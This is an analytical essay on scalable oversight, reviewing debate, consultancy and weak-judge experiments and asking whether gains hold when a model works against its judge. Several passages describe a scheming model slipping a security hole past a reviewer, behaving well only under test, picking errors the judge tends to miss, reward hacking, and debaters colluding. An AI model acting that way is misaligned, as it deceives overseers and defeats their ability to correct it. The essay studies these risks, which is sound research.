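# Does AI oversight improve with capability only while models are not working against the judge?

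## What the argument claims

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than whoever checks their work. The checker, called the judge or overseer, is the person or model that decides whether another model's output is right or acceptable. The model being checked is the overseen model, and the difference in skill between the two is the capability gap. In several experiments, judges weaker than the overseen models did better as those models grew stronger. Researchers disagree about whether this would still happen if a model worked against its judge, because they disagree about what made the judges better.

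Developers need a judge, even if it is weaker than the model, because they train models on its verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, people score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can still judge the result. The hardest tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find without help.

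A stronger judge is also usually unavailable. The newest model is often the most capable one its developer has, and letting it grade itself assumes it can be trusted, which is what the grading is meant to establish. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), regard it as a natural course of development for a previous-generation model to judge the next one during training. Sometimes the judge is weaker only because it lacks time. Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), argues that in the more central case, people could understand any single action if they studied it long enough, but the model takes far too many actions for that. On his view, a "weaker" judge might be a good engineer who has forty code changes to approve in one morning.

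### A curve that rises with capability

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 code changes from an older model. Forty contain a fault, and she rejects 16 of the faulty ones. A newer model then submits 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and she rejects 12 of those. Her error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, has risen from 40% to 60%, although she has learned nothing in between. Perhaps the newer model writes clearer explanations, which make its faults easier to spot. This is a favourable scaling trend, meaning a measured rise in the quality of oversight as the overseen model becomes more capable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls rising judge accuracy of this kind a key objective of scalable oversight.

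Accuracy and error detection can come apart, however. If $q$ is the share of outputs that are right, $a$ the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and $d$ the error detection rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q \cdot a + (1 - q) \cdot d.$$

A reviewer who approves everything has $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, so her accuracy equals $q$. It rises from 60% to 80% between the two models even though she catches no faults. In training, approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a mistaken approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

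### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, one of two protocols that recur in this research. Two models argue before a judge, who decides which is right, and one model's win is the other's loss. Their hope for debate depends on the empirical claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples shows how a very limited judge could catch a very strong liar. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a million, which the judge cannot check. She must also state how many lie below half a million. If her total is false, she has miscounted at least one half of the range, and Bob, the other debater, points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle the class of problems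 called NP when one party supplies an answer. When two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle the class PSPACE, which theorists believe to be far larger. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and leave open whether human judges and real models behave anything like it.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of human feedback, and they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway, which is much closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer in ordinary use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

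Experimenters must also imitate the capability gap, either by hiding information from the judge or by using a less capable model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cautions that these methods may not reproduce the gap between people and superhuman AI. That concern would apply even if the overseen model were perfectly honest. The argument about opposition is separate, because it concerns whether the model uses its skill against the judge, whatever the size of the gap.

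### One code change under four conditions

A model submits a code change to fix a fault in a company's login service. A reviewer has to decide whether the change works and whether it opens a security hole.

Under **honest assistance**, the model submits the change it judges to be correct, along with its tests and an explanation. The change may still be wrong, but the mistakes occur where the task is hard, and no part of the explanation is meant to hide them. For example, if the model notes that it did not test expired passwords, the reviewer knows to check that case.

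In **assigned opposition**, an experimenter picks a side and tells the model to argue for it, for example that the change is safe when it is not. In a debate, a second model argues the reverse. The 2024 experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues fit this condition. A model assigned a side can use its general skill in argument, but it has not practiced on this reviewer or had a chance to learn which bad arguments persuade her.

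Training supplies that practice. Under **training pressure**, the developer uses the reviewer's verdicts as the model's reward over thousands of submissions, which reinforces whatever won her approval. If she tends to approve changes with long, confident comments, the model learns to write more of them and isn't penalised for the faults she misses. This is reward hacking, which means gaining a higher score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The model doesn't need to plan this, since selection on the score is enough to produce it. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), patching each exploit as it appears is a poor defence because such retraining cannot reliably stop a model from exploiting weaknesses nobody has foreseen.

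Under **strategic opposition**, the model has its own aim, perhaps to keep a way into the login service, and takes the reviewer into account when choosing how to behave. "Aim" can mean just that the model picks outputs that bring about a certain outcome, even as circumstances change. Such a model could submit ninety-nine sound repairs and put a security hole in the hundredth, in a file that the reviewer rarely opens. It could also submit only sound work while it detected signs of a test. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use the word *scheming* for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described the same danger as a "treacherous turn".

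These conditions are not clearly separate. Training pressure may itself produce strategic opposition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, draws on earlier theory to suggest that once the training process matters to what a model is pursuing, the model may comply as a tactic. Researchers also prompt models to play saboteurs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this role Houdini and pits it against a monitor called the Guard. A prompted Houdini plans against its judge, as a strategic model would, but its aim comes from the prompt and lasts only as long as the exercise. How much weight such experiments deserve as evidence depends on which of the two conditions they resemble more.

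### The premises

The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Researchers measured the favourable scaling trends under the milder conditions, chiefly honest assistance and assigned opposition.
2. Capability helps the judge there for reasons that depend on the condition. An honest model's added skill goes into being right and explaining why. In a debate, each side's added skill goes into exposing the other's errors.
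3. A strategic model removes those reasons, because it can use its added skill to choose which errors to make, when to make them and how to keep this particular judge from noticing.
4. Therefore the curves do not extend to a strategic model.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a short version of the argument in July 2024, when he discussed Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' results in his newsletter *AI #72: Denying the Future*. He reasoned that because the stronger model in that study was not deceptive, a weak judge could hardly do better than to trust it, but that this strategy "breaks down catastrophically when you need the judge the most". *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) raises a related suspicion that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels may be exploiting their supervisors' limits, despite the promising results.

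The researchers largely grant the first premise. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues say that they only prompted models to play their roles, and that developers had already tuned those models for honesty, which may have hampered the dishonest side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained their models against a judge. They also tried instructing the models to mislead, but call this a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misalignment to future work.

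The second premise is easiest to see when the model is honest. *Confirmation Bias*, a paper on the errors of human evaluators, describes a judge who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest. Her accuracy improves with every better model, but she contributes less and less, and the paper concludes that her strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as capability increases. If the model then stops being honest, her method will not reveal the change.

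The third premise is harder to support for debate. In the prime-counting example Alice is lying, and the method still works because Bob wins by exposing her. A wish to deceive therefore does not defeat debate by itself, but debate can fail if the debaters have goals outside the game. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, and that model's aim is better served when the security hole survives, Bob may do best to lose. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their version of debate assumes two debaters who argue in earnest, and that advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge. Debate can also fail if real judges have weaknesses that a skilled liar can exploit faster than an honest opponent can repair the damage. The third premise is therefore close to self-evident for a judge who defers, plausible for consultancy, and in need of a good deal of support for debate between models that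 stand to gain from each other's mistakes.

### A strong version and a weak one

People who accept the four steps may draw either of two conclusions. The strong one is that the trend will reverse under strategic opposition, so that more capable models receive worse oversight. The weak one is only that curves from the milder conditions are no evidence either way about a strategic model.

The strong version needs one more detail before anyone can test it, namely whether the judge improves too. The framework of Engels and colleagues makes the point precisely. They give each model one Elo rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$, on the scale that chess uses, so that

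$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, about 24% when it trails by 200 points, and about 9% when it trails by 400. Each rating rises with general capability at its own slope, between a floor of incompetence and a ceiling where more intelligence no longer helps. If the judge stays fixed, any rise in the Houdini rating lowers the Guard's chances, so the strong version is nearly guaranteed as long as skill at evasion grows at all with capability. If the judge and the overseen model improve in step, the outcome depends on which slope is steeper, and the strong version assumes that capability improves evasion more than detection.

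An error detection rate that held steady or rose as both the models and the judge improved would count against that bet, provided the models had been trained to have a known incentive to evade the judge. The incentive has to be known because a strategic model might behave well during the measurement.

Different evidence would undermine the weak version. Suppose researchers measured the slopes of a dozen protocols under assigned opposition, then trained models to beat the judge and measured again. If the first slopes predicted the second, curves from assigned opposition would be informative about strategic opposition. A collapse under strategic opposition would confirm the strong version, and it would be consistent with the weak version as long as the earlier curves had shown no sign of it.

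Read literally, "no evidence either way" is too strong. If weak judges had failed even with honest models, everyone would have become more pessimistic about strategic ones, so by the rules of probability a success must raise confidence at least a little. The increase may well be tiny. If someone gives oversight of strategic models a 30% chance of working, is 90% confident of seeing a favourable curve, and would drop to 5% without one, then seeing the curve should raise their estimate to about 33%. The weaker claim that the curves are only slight evidence is defensible, and the more confidently people expected the curves, the weaker that evidence is.

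### The main replies

Critics of the argument have several answers besides the defence of debate above. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contend that a critic trained alongside the overseen model can keep a weak judge reliable under training pressure. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that better oversight can also make scheming less likely to arise at all, in which case favourable trends matter most before any strategic model exists. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* treats opposition as a matter of degree, which experimenters can adjust by changing how strongly they reward a model for working against a flawed overseer. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), some apparent misalignment is a performance that models put on for researchers, which would make strategic opposition rarer than demonstrations of it suggest.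 Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early models not much smarter than people, against which cheaper review would be worth having even if no favourable trend extended to a superhuman planner.

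## When the model gives its own honest answer

Honest assistance is the condition closest to everyday use of AI systems. It is also where a favourable scaling trend is easiest to obtain, because the judge's accuracy tends to rise whenever the model's does.

### Accuracy and error detection

It helps here to rewrite the accuracy formula from the previous section in terms of the judge's two kinds of mistake. Let $a$ now stand for the model's own accuracy (the earlier $q$), $f$ for the share of right answers that the judge wrongly rejects, and $d$, as before, for the error detection rate. Then

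$$\text{judge's accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)d.$$

The first term counts the right answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers she rejects. Suppose that $f$ is 0.05 for both an older model with accuracy 0.60 and a newer one with accuracy 0.95. If the judge catches half of the older model's errors, her accuracy is $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. If she catches only a fifth of the newer model's errors, her accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.91$. Her measured accuracy rises by fourteen points, although she has become much worse at finding errors.

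Such a fall in $d$ is plausible even when the model is perfectly honest, because a better model probably stops making the easy mistakes first, and those were the ones the judge could spot. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models produced outputs that were harder to criticise, but also became better critics.

The gain in accuracy is still worth having. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge lets through 200 wrong ones from the older model and only 40 from the newer one, so anyone who relies on the accepted outputs is better off. But the model supplied the whole improvement. A judge who approved everything would have scored 95% with the newer model, four points more than this judge managed by checking. In general, checking beats blanket approval only if

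$$(1-a)d > a f,$$

which means that she must catch more errors than she throws away right answers. At $a = 0.60$ she passes easily. At $a = 0.95$, with the same $f$, she would have to catch 95% of the errors just to break even. That doesn't make her useless, since one security hole may cost more than several needless rejections, but it does mean that a rising accuracy curve is weak evidence that she is contributing anything.

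Suppose the newer model chooses which errors to submit. The error detection rate is an average over kinds of error. If a share $w_i$ of the wrong outputs are of kind $i$, and the judge catches that kind with probability $d_i$, then $d = \sum_i w_i d_i$. With an honest model, the difficulty of the task determines the shares. If half of its errors are of a kind she catches 35% of the time and half are of a kind she catches 5% of the time, $d$ is the 20% used above. A model that submits only the second kind lowers $d$ to 0.05, even though the judge works exactly as before. The first term of the accuracy formula does not change, and her accuracy drops by less than one point, which an experiment with a few hundred questions would be very unlikely to detect.

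The model could also control how often it is wrong. If it answered correctly 99% of the time and limited its errors to the other 1%, and the judge never caught them, the judge's measured accuracy would be higher than with the honest model.

| Overseen model | $a$ | $d$ | Judge's accuracy | Wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, honest | 0.60 | 0.50 | 77.0% | 200 |
| Newer, honest | 0.95 | 0.20 | 91.3% | 40 |
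| Newer, submits the errors she tends to miss | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 48 |
| Newer, rarely wrong, errors she never catches | 0.99 | 0 | 94.1% | 10 |

In every row, $f = 0.05$. The last column weights all wrong outputs equally. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but ten security holes that a model chose deliberately could easily do more harm than forty accidental errors.

### People who consult a model

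An influential early experiment with people as judges seemed to show that the judges add a good deal. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried out sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experimenter uses the experts' answers only to mark the results.

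The participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which is weak by today's standards. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn from school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story. On MMLU, people working alone got 57% right, the model got 57% when asked directly and 66% with the best prompting method, and people with the model got 75%. On QuALITY, people alone got 49%, the model got 59% when asked directly and 67% with the best prompting method, and people with the model got 77%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% or above on both.

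The participants attributed their success to how they questioned the assistant. They asked it for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a false answer wouldn't influence their thinking. They asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic. If this account is right, the participants were doing real oversight.

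Bowman and colleagues themselves raise most of the following reasons for caution. The results for each task come from four people, because the researchers dropped one participant from each group who had done far better alone than the others and had beaten the model. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could expect. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. When the pooled MMLU answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. The researchers don't think their results justify using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems.

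A later paper, *Confirmation Bias*, suggests that some of the gain may come from people answering what they know and deferring on the rest. It counts how many messages people sent before answering, both in the original conversations and in a replication with a stronger model. If cross-examination helped, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. On MMLU the opposite was true. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, compared with 3.6 and 5.8 in the replication. They did best on questions where they had sent no messages.

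How much could such a rule deliver? Suppose that people know the answer to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guess the rest. A score of 57.2% alone then implies that $k$ is about 0.43. If they take the model's word on everything else, and the model is as accurate there as it is overall, they will score

$$k + (1-k)a = 0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756,$$

or 75.6%, and the measured figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck. Questions that people don't know are probably harder for the model too, which would lower the estimate, and good prompting would raise it. Still, the calculation shows that the rule could produce a gain of this size without anyone examining an argument.

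Under this rule, the person adds $k(1-a)$ to the model's score alone. That was about 18 points for the 2022 model, and it would be about 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. The gain could be even smaller if future models know most of what people know, as the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* predicts, because their remaining errors would then fall on questions where the person can't help. An experimenter can keep the person from gaining anything by deferring to the model by assigning its side at random, since a single advocate would then be wrong half the time.

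The evidence from the transcripts is only a correlation. Hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if each extra message helped. The rule also doesn't explain the results on QuALITY, where conversation length made no difference. Nobody could have known the stories in advance. The calculation above gives 72% for that task, about five points short of what people achieved with the model's help. Participants there asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked it up in the story. This method didn't depend on trust because the model couldn't change the text, though it could still mislead them about which passage mattered.

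### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The same researchers then ran two experiments of their own, using questions where prior knowledge would help little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right exactly 75% of the time.

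In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Alone, they got 55% right, barely better than chance. After the conversation they got 71%, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Half the participants had also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and their advantage was concentrated on the questions the model had got wrong. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* labels that last finding exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to the test in advance.

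In 72 conversations, a person reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. So some people caught errors by questioning the model, as the participants in 2022 said they had. But *Confirmation Bias* warns that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model, or an honest one whose false beliefs are consistent.

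The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised their estimate, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. They knew GPT-4 was usually right, but not always. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

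GPT-4's list of research questions did not help participants. Those who had it got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference well within chance. Following GPT-4 on every question would have scored 75%. In terms of the inequality above, participants rejected about as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones. Part of the problem was the list itself, as experts judged that only 39% of the questions on it were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

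More worryingly, after 20 minutes of research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their written notes suggest why. Several concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. A person who searches for the claims in an explanation will usually find support for some of them, because a wrong answer can rest on mostly true statements. *Confirmation Bias* takes its title from this tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research helped, but not enough to overcome their starting assumption.

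GPT-4's contribution looks even smaller when compared with the results of ten people who did the same task with web search and no AI. They averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The assisted participants' scores clustered much more tightly around the model's own score, as one would expect if most of them largely followed its answers. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the unassisted group had only ten people and the researchers recruited them separately.

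The researchers say their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general, because they tested simple protocols on two-option questions, with lay judges in fields where checking is hard. Expert judges might have resisted the bias, as might people using a stronger protocol, such as a debate of several rounds. The second experiment used a single model at a single level of skill, so it cannot show whether a better model would raise or lower error detection. It matters to the argument about opposition mainly because it shows that honest assistance alone can produce good accuracy and poor error detection together.

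### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that a second opinion can make a large difference to weak judges, which it would not do if those judges could only defer. The judges were language models, and the tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A program can check the answers to both kinds of task.

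In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as critic, then decides whether it agrees. A weaker model reads the exchange and judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, which has no critic. In both setups the judge sees the whole problem and solution, so the critic cannot help merely by revealing hidden facts.

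The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of incorrect ones that it accepts, and $FN$ the number of correct ones that it rejects. A second F1 score does the same for "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60%, but its two F1 scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. The measure therefore penalises pure deference.

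| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
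| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected right solutions roughly as often as before. Pure deference cannot explain this, since a judge that just trusted the proposer would accept the same wrong solutions whether or not a critic spoke. Giving the judge more to read was not enough either. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second independent consultant, which produced no significant gain for the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller one worse.

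The detailed results mostly rule out the possibility that the critic only made the judges more suspicious of everything. Macro-F1 alone can't rule this out, because a judge that rules at random scores better when it accepts half of the solutions than when it accepts nine in ten. When the larger Qwen judge saw the critic's opening statement as well as the bare solution, its acceptance of wrong solutions fell by 35 points and its acceptance of right ones rose by about 2. The Gemini judge showed a similar pattern, but the Opus judge did not. It had been too harsh without a critic, and the critic's opening statement made it accept 33 points more of the right solutions but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. Its error detection got worse on that comparison, even though its macro-F1 improved by 14 points.

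#### The condition for a gain

The three pairings that succeeded were those where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by reading the solution alone. In the two that failed, the critic was barely better than the judge. Critics in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough for success. Models that solved 60 to 74% of the problems classified 76 to 91% of solutions correctly.

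The judges also behaved differently in the successful and failed pairings. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it did so in 78–100% of cases. In the two failed pairings, it did so less often once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate, where it mostly summarised each side's claims.

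The successful judges may have been deferring in part to the critic, though not to the proposer. Their scores came within three points of the critic's own, which would happen whether they checked its objections carefully or usually took its word. The transcripts are better evidence for checking, but a judge can write out a derivation and still follow the critic when the derivation contradicts it. If much of the gain comes from deferring to a critic better than the judges, the value of that gain depends on the critic being honest.

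Much of the gain from debate depended on the judge being weak. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, consultancy improved and debate did not change, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The original instructions had also worsened the consultancy judge's performance by telling it to distrust the proposer's defence of its own solution. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage with the smaller judge was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate for that pairing.

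The three pairings that gained were the most capable ones, but five pairings from four families of models are too few to establish a favourable scaling trend. Both puzzle pairings are among the three that gained, so the task, model capability and the critic's lead over the judge vary together, and the researchers say they cannot cleanly separate them. They recommend measuring the critic's lead before relying on a debate. That requires a set of problems with known answers, which is easy to get for code but much harder for experimental design, for example.

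#### Why this is not adversarial debate

Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate, and they acknowledge that their debate is not adversarial. Neither model has to defend a claim it would itself label false. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose together. The researchers chose this design to make the comparison fair, because a consultant that must argue for an answer it would never have given is an artificially weak baseline for debate. A single critique produced the full benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

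The experiment is therefore a case of honest assistance, with two honest opinions instead of one. The critic succeeds because a model that looks at a problem a second time often finds a mistake it made in good faith the first time. The critic might not help against a deliberate mistake if both copies of the model shared the aim behind it, as in the earlier case of Alice and Bob. The researchers also did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, so neither the proposer nor the critic could learn which false statements these judges would believe.

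## When debaters are assigned opposite sides

When two copies of one model argue for opposite answers, a judge cannot succeed just by trusting the model, because believing one copy means disbelieving the other. Such trust explains much of judges' good accuracy when a model assists them honestly. The best-known trends of oversight improving with capability come from debates with assigned sides, chiefly from three experiments published in 2023 and 2024.

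### A story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues, at New York University, took only hard questions from QuALITY, the dataset about long stories that Bowman and colleagues had also used. They offered two answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Because the stories were fiction, the judge could rarely guess the answer beforehand.

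Most of the debaters were people, including twelve members of the university's debating team. Each debater's score depended on the final probability the judge gave their answer, and a leaderboard ranked the debaters who were best at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. This result improved on experiments in 2022, which used shorter debates on the same collection and found no significant benefit.

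To vary the debaters' strength, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4, which argued worse than the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. Moving from GPT-4 to the human debaters raised accuracy by six percentage points in debate and lowered it by six in consultancy. This is the earliest version of the favourable curve, and it has only two data points. With 87 debates in one group and 154 in the other, the six-point rise in debate has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily have produced it.

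The judges' mistakes are better evidence than the averages. Judges got about two dozen of the human debates wrong, and in 46% of those the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. With more skill, honest debaters should miss less of the important evidence, while dishonest consultants should get better at withholding it. But Michael and colleagues point out that dishonest debaters would improve as well, so the net effect needs measuring.

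GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges got the question right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges in 40% of cases. Part of the high accuracy with GPT-4 consultants therefore came from a weakness that a more capable model, or one more willing to deceive, might not have.

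### Twenty debaters and a rising curve

Plotting a curve takes debaters at more than two levels of skill. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story and the verified quotations but replaced the human debaters with language models. They built twenty debaters from four models, mostly by best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and a second model, imitating the judge, picks the most persuasive. A larger N gives a more persuasive debater without retraining. For some debaters, another model criticised a draft, which was then revised.

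A tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo gave each debater an Elo rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The higher its rating, the more often the judge picked the right answer. Nobody had told the debaters which answers were right or rewarded them for helping the judge. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness had made the verdicts more accurate, at least on these stories.

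With the strongest debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without any help, the model judge was right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. In consultancy, the figures were 54% and 78%, and the model judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

That decline in consultancy looks like a striking contrast, but simple arithmetic explains part of it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. If the judge sides with the consultant in a share $r$ of all cases, where $r$ is at least one half, then even in the best case

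$$\text{accuracy} \le 1.5 - r,$$

because any agreement beyond 50% must include some wrong answers. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, remarks that the judge believed Khan's consultants roughly 90% of the time. No judge with that habit can score above 60%. Since a consultant's measured skill is simply how often the judge agrees with it, accuracy has to approach 50% as that skill approaches its maximum. Debate has no such ceiling, because one side must lose every time, however persuasive both become.

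### Nine tasks, and a weaker trend

Hiding a story from the judge is an unusual way to make the judge weak. A person supervising a much more capable system may see all the same information and still fail to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. The ninth combined text and images.

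The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and consultant, with four judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with answering alone, which is a more demanding baseline, debate helped every judge except Gemma when the article was hidden from them. On tasks where nothing was hidden, reasonably competent judges that were weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

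To test whether stronger debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared four models and a best-of-4 version of the strongest. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debaters with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan's study. On the other text tasks, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. The researchers call the result a weakly positive sign for debate.

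| Experiment | Hidden from the judge | How debater strength varied | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | Story | People compared with GPT-4 | 84% (people), 78% (GPT-4) | 74% (people), 80% (GPT-4) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Story | Strongest debaters only | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Story | Twenty debaters from four models | 76% with the strongest | 54% with the strongest |
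| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, model judges | Article in three tasks, nothing in six | Five debaters from four models | Above consultancy on every task | Below debate on every task |

In the main curves of both 2024 experiments, the judge was at least as capable in general as the debaters, so the curves mostly show what happens as debaters approach the judge's ability rather than exceed it. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge itself and weaker models. When the two groups tried less capable judges, strong debaters still improved the verdicts in Khan's experiment, and the pattern was broadly similar in Kenton's.

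### The advantage of arguing for the truth

A simple model shows what has to happen for such a curve to rise. Let $h$ be the skill of the honest debater, $s$ the skill of the dishonest one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The honest side wins with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(t + k(h - s)\big),$$

where $k$ sets how much a difference in skill matters and $t$ is the advantage of arguing for the truth. If the debaters are equally skilled, the second term vanishes and the judge's accuracy is $\sigma(t)$. At $t = 0$ she might as well toss a coin, at $t = 1.1$ she is right 75% of the time, and at $t = 1.4$ she is right 80% of the time.

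Improving both debaters by the same amount therefore does not help the judge. The curve rises only if $t$ grows with capability, so a more capable model must improve more at arguing for true answers than at arguing for false ones.

Khan and colleagues measured almost exactly this by giving each debater one Elo rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. On their scale, $t$ is the first rating minus the second, multiplied by about 0.0058, so a lead of 191 points for the right answer corresponds to 75% accuracy and a lead of 243 points to 80%. They found that the lead widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a lead for all their debaters, but it widened only slightly on the tasks with a hidden article and showed no clear trend on the others.

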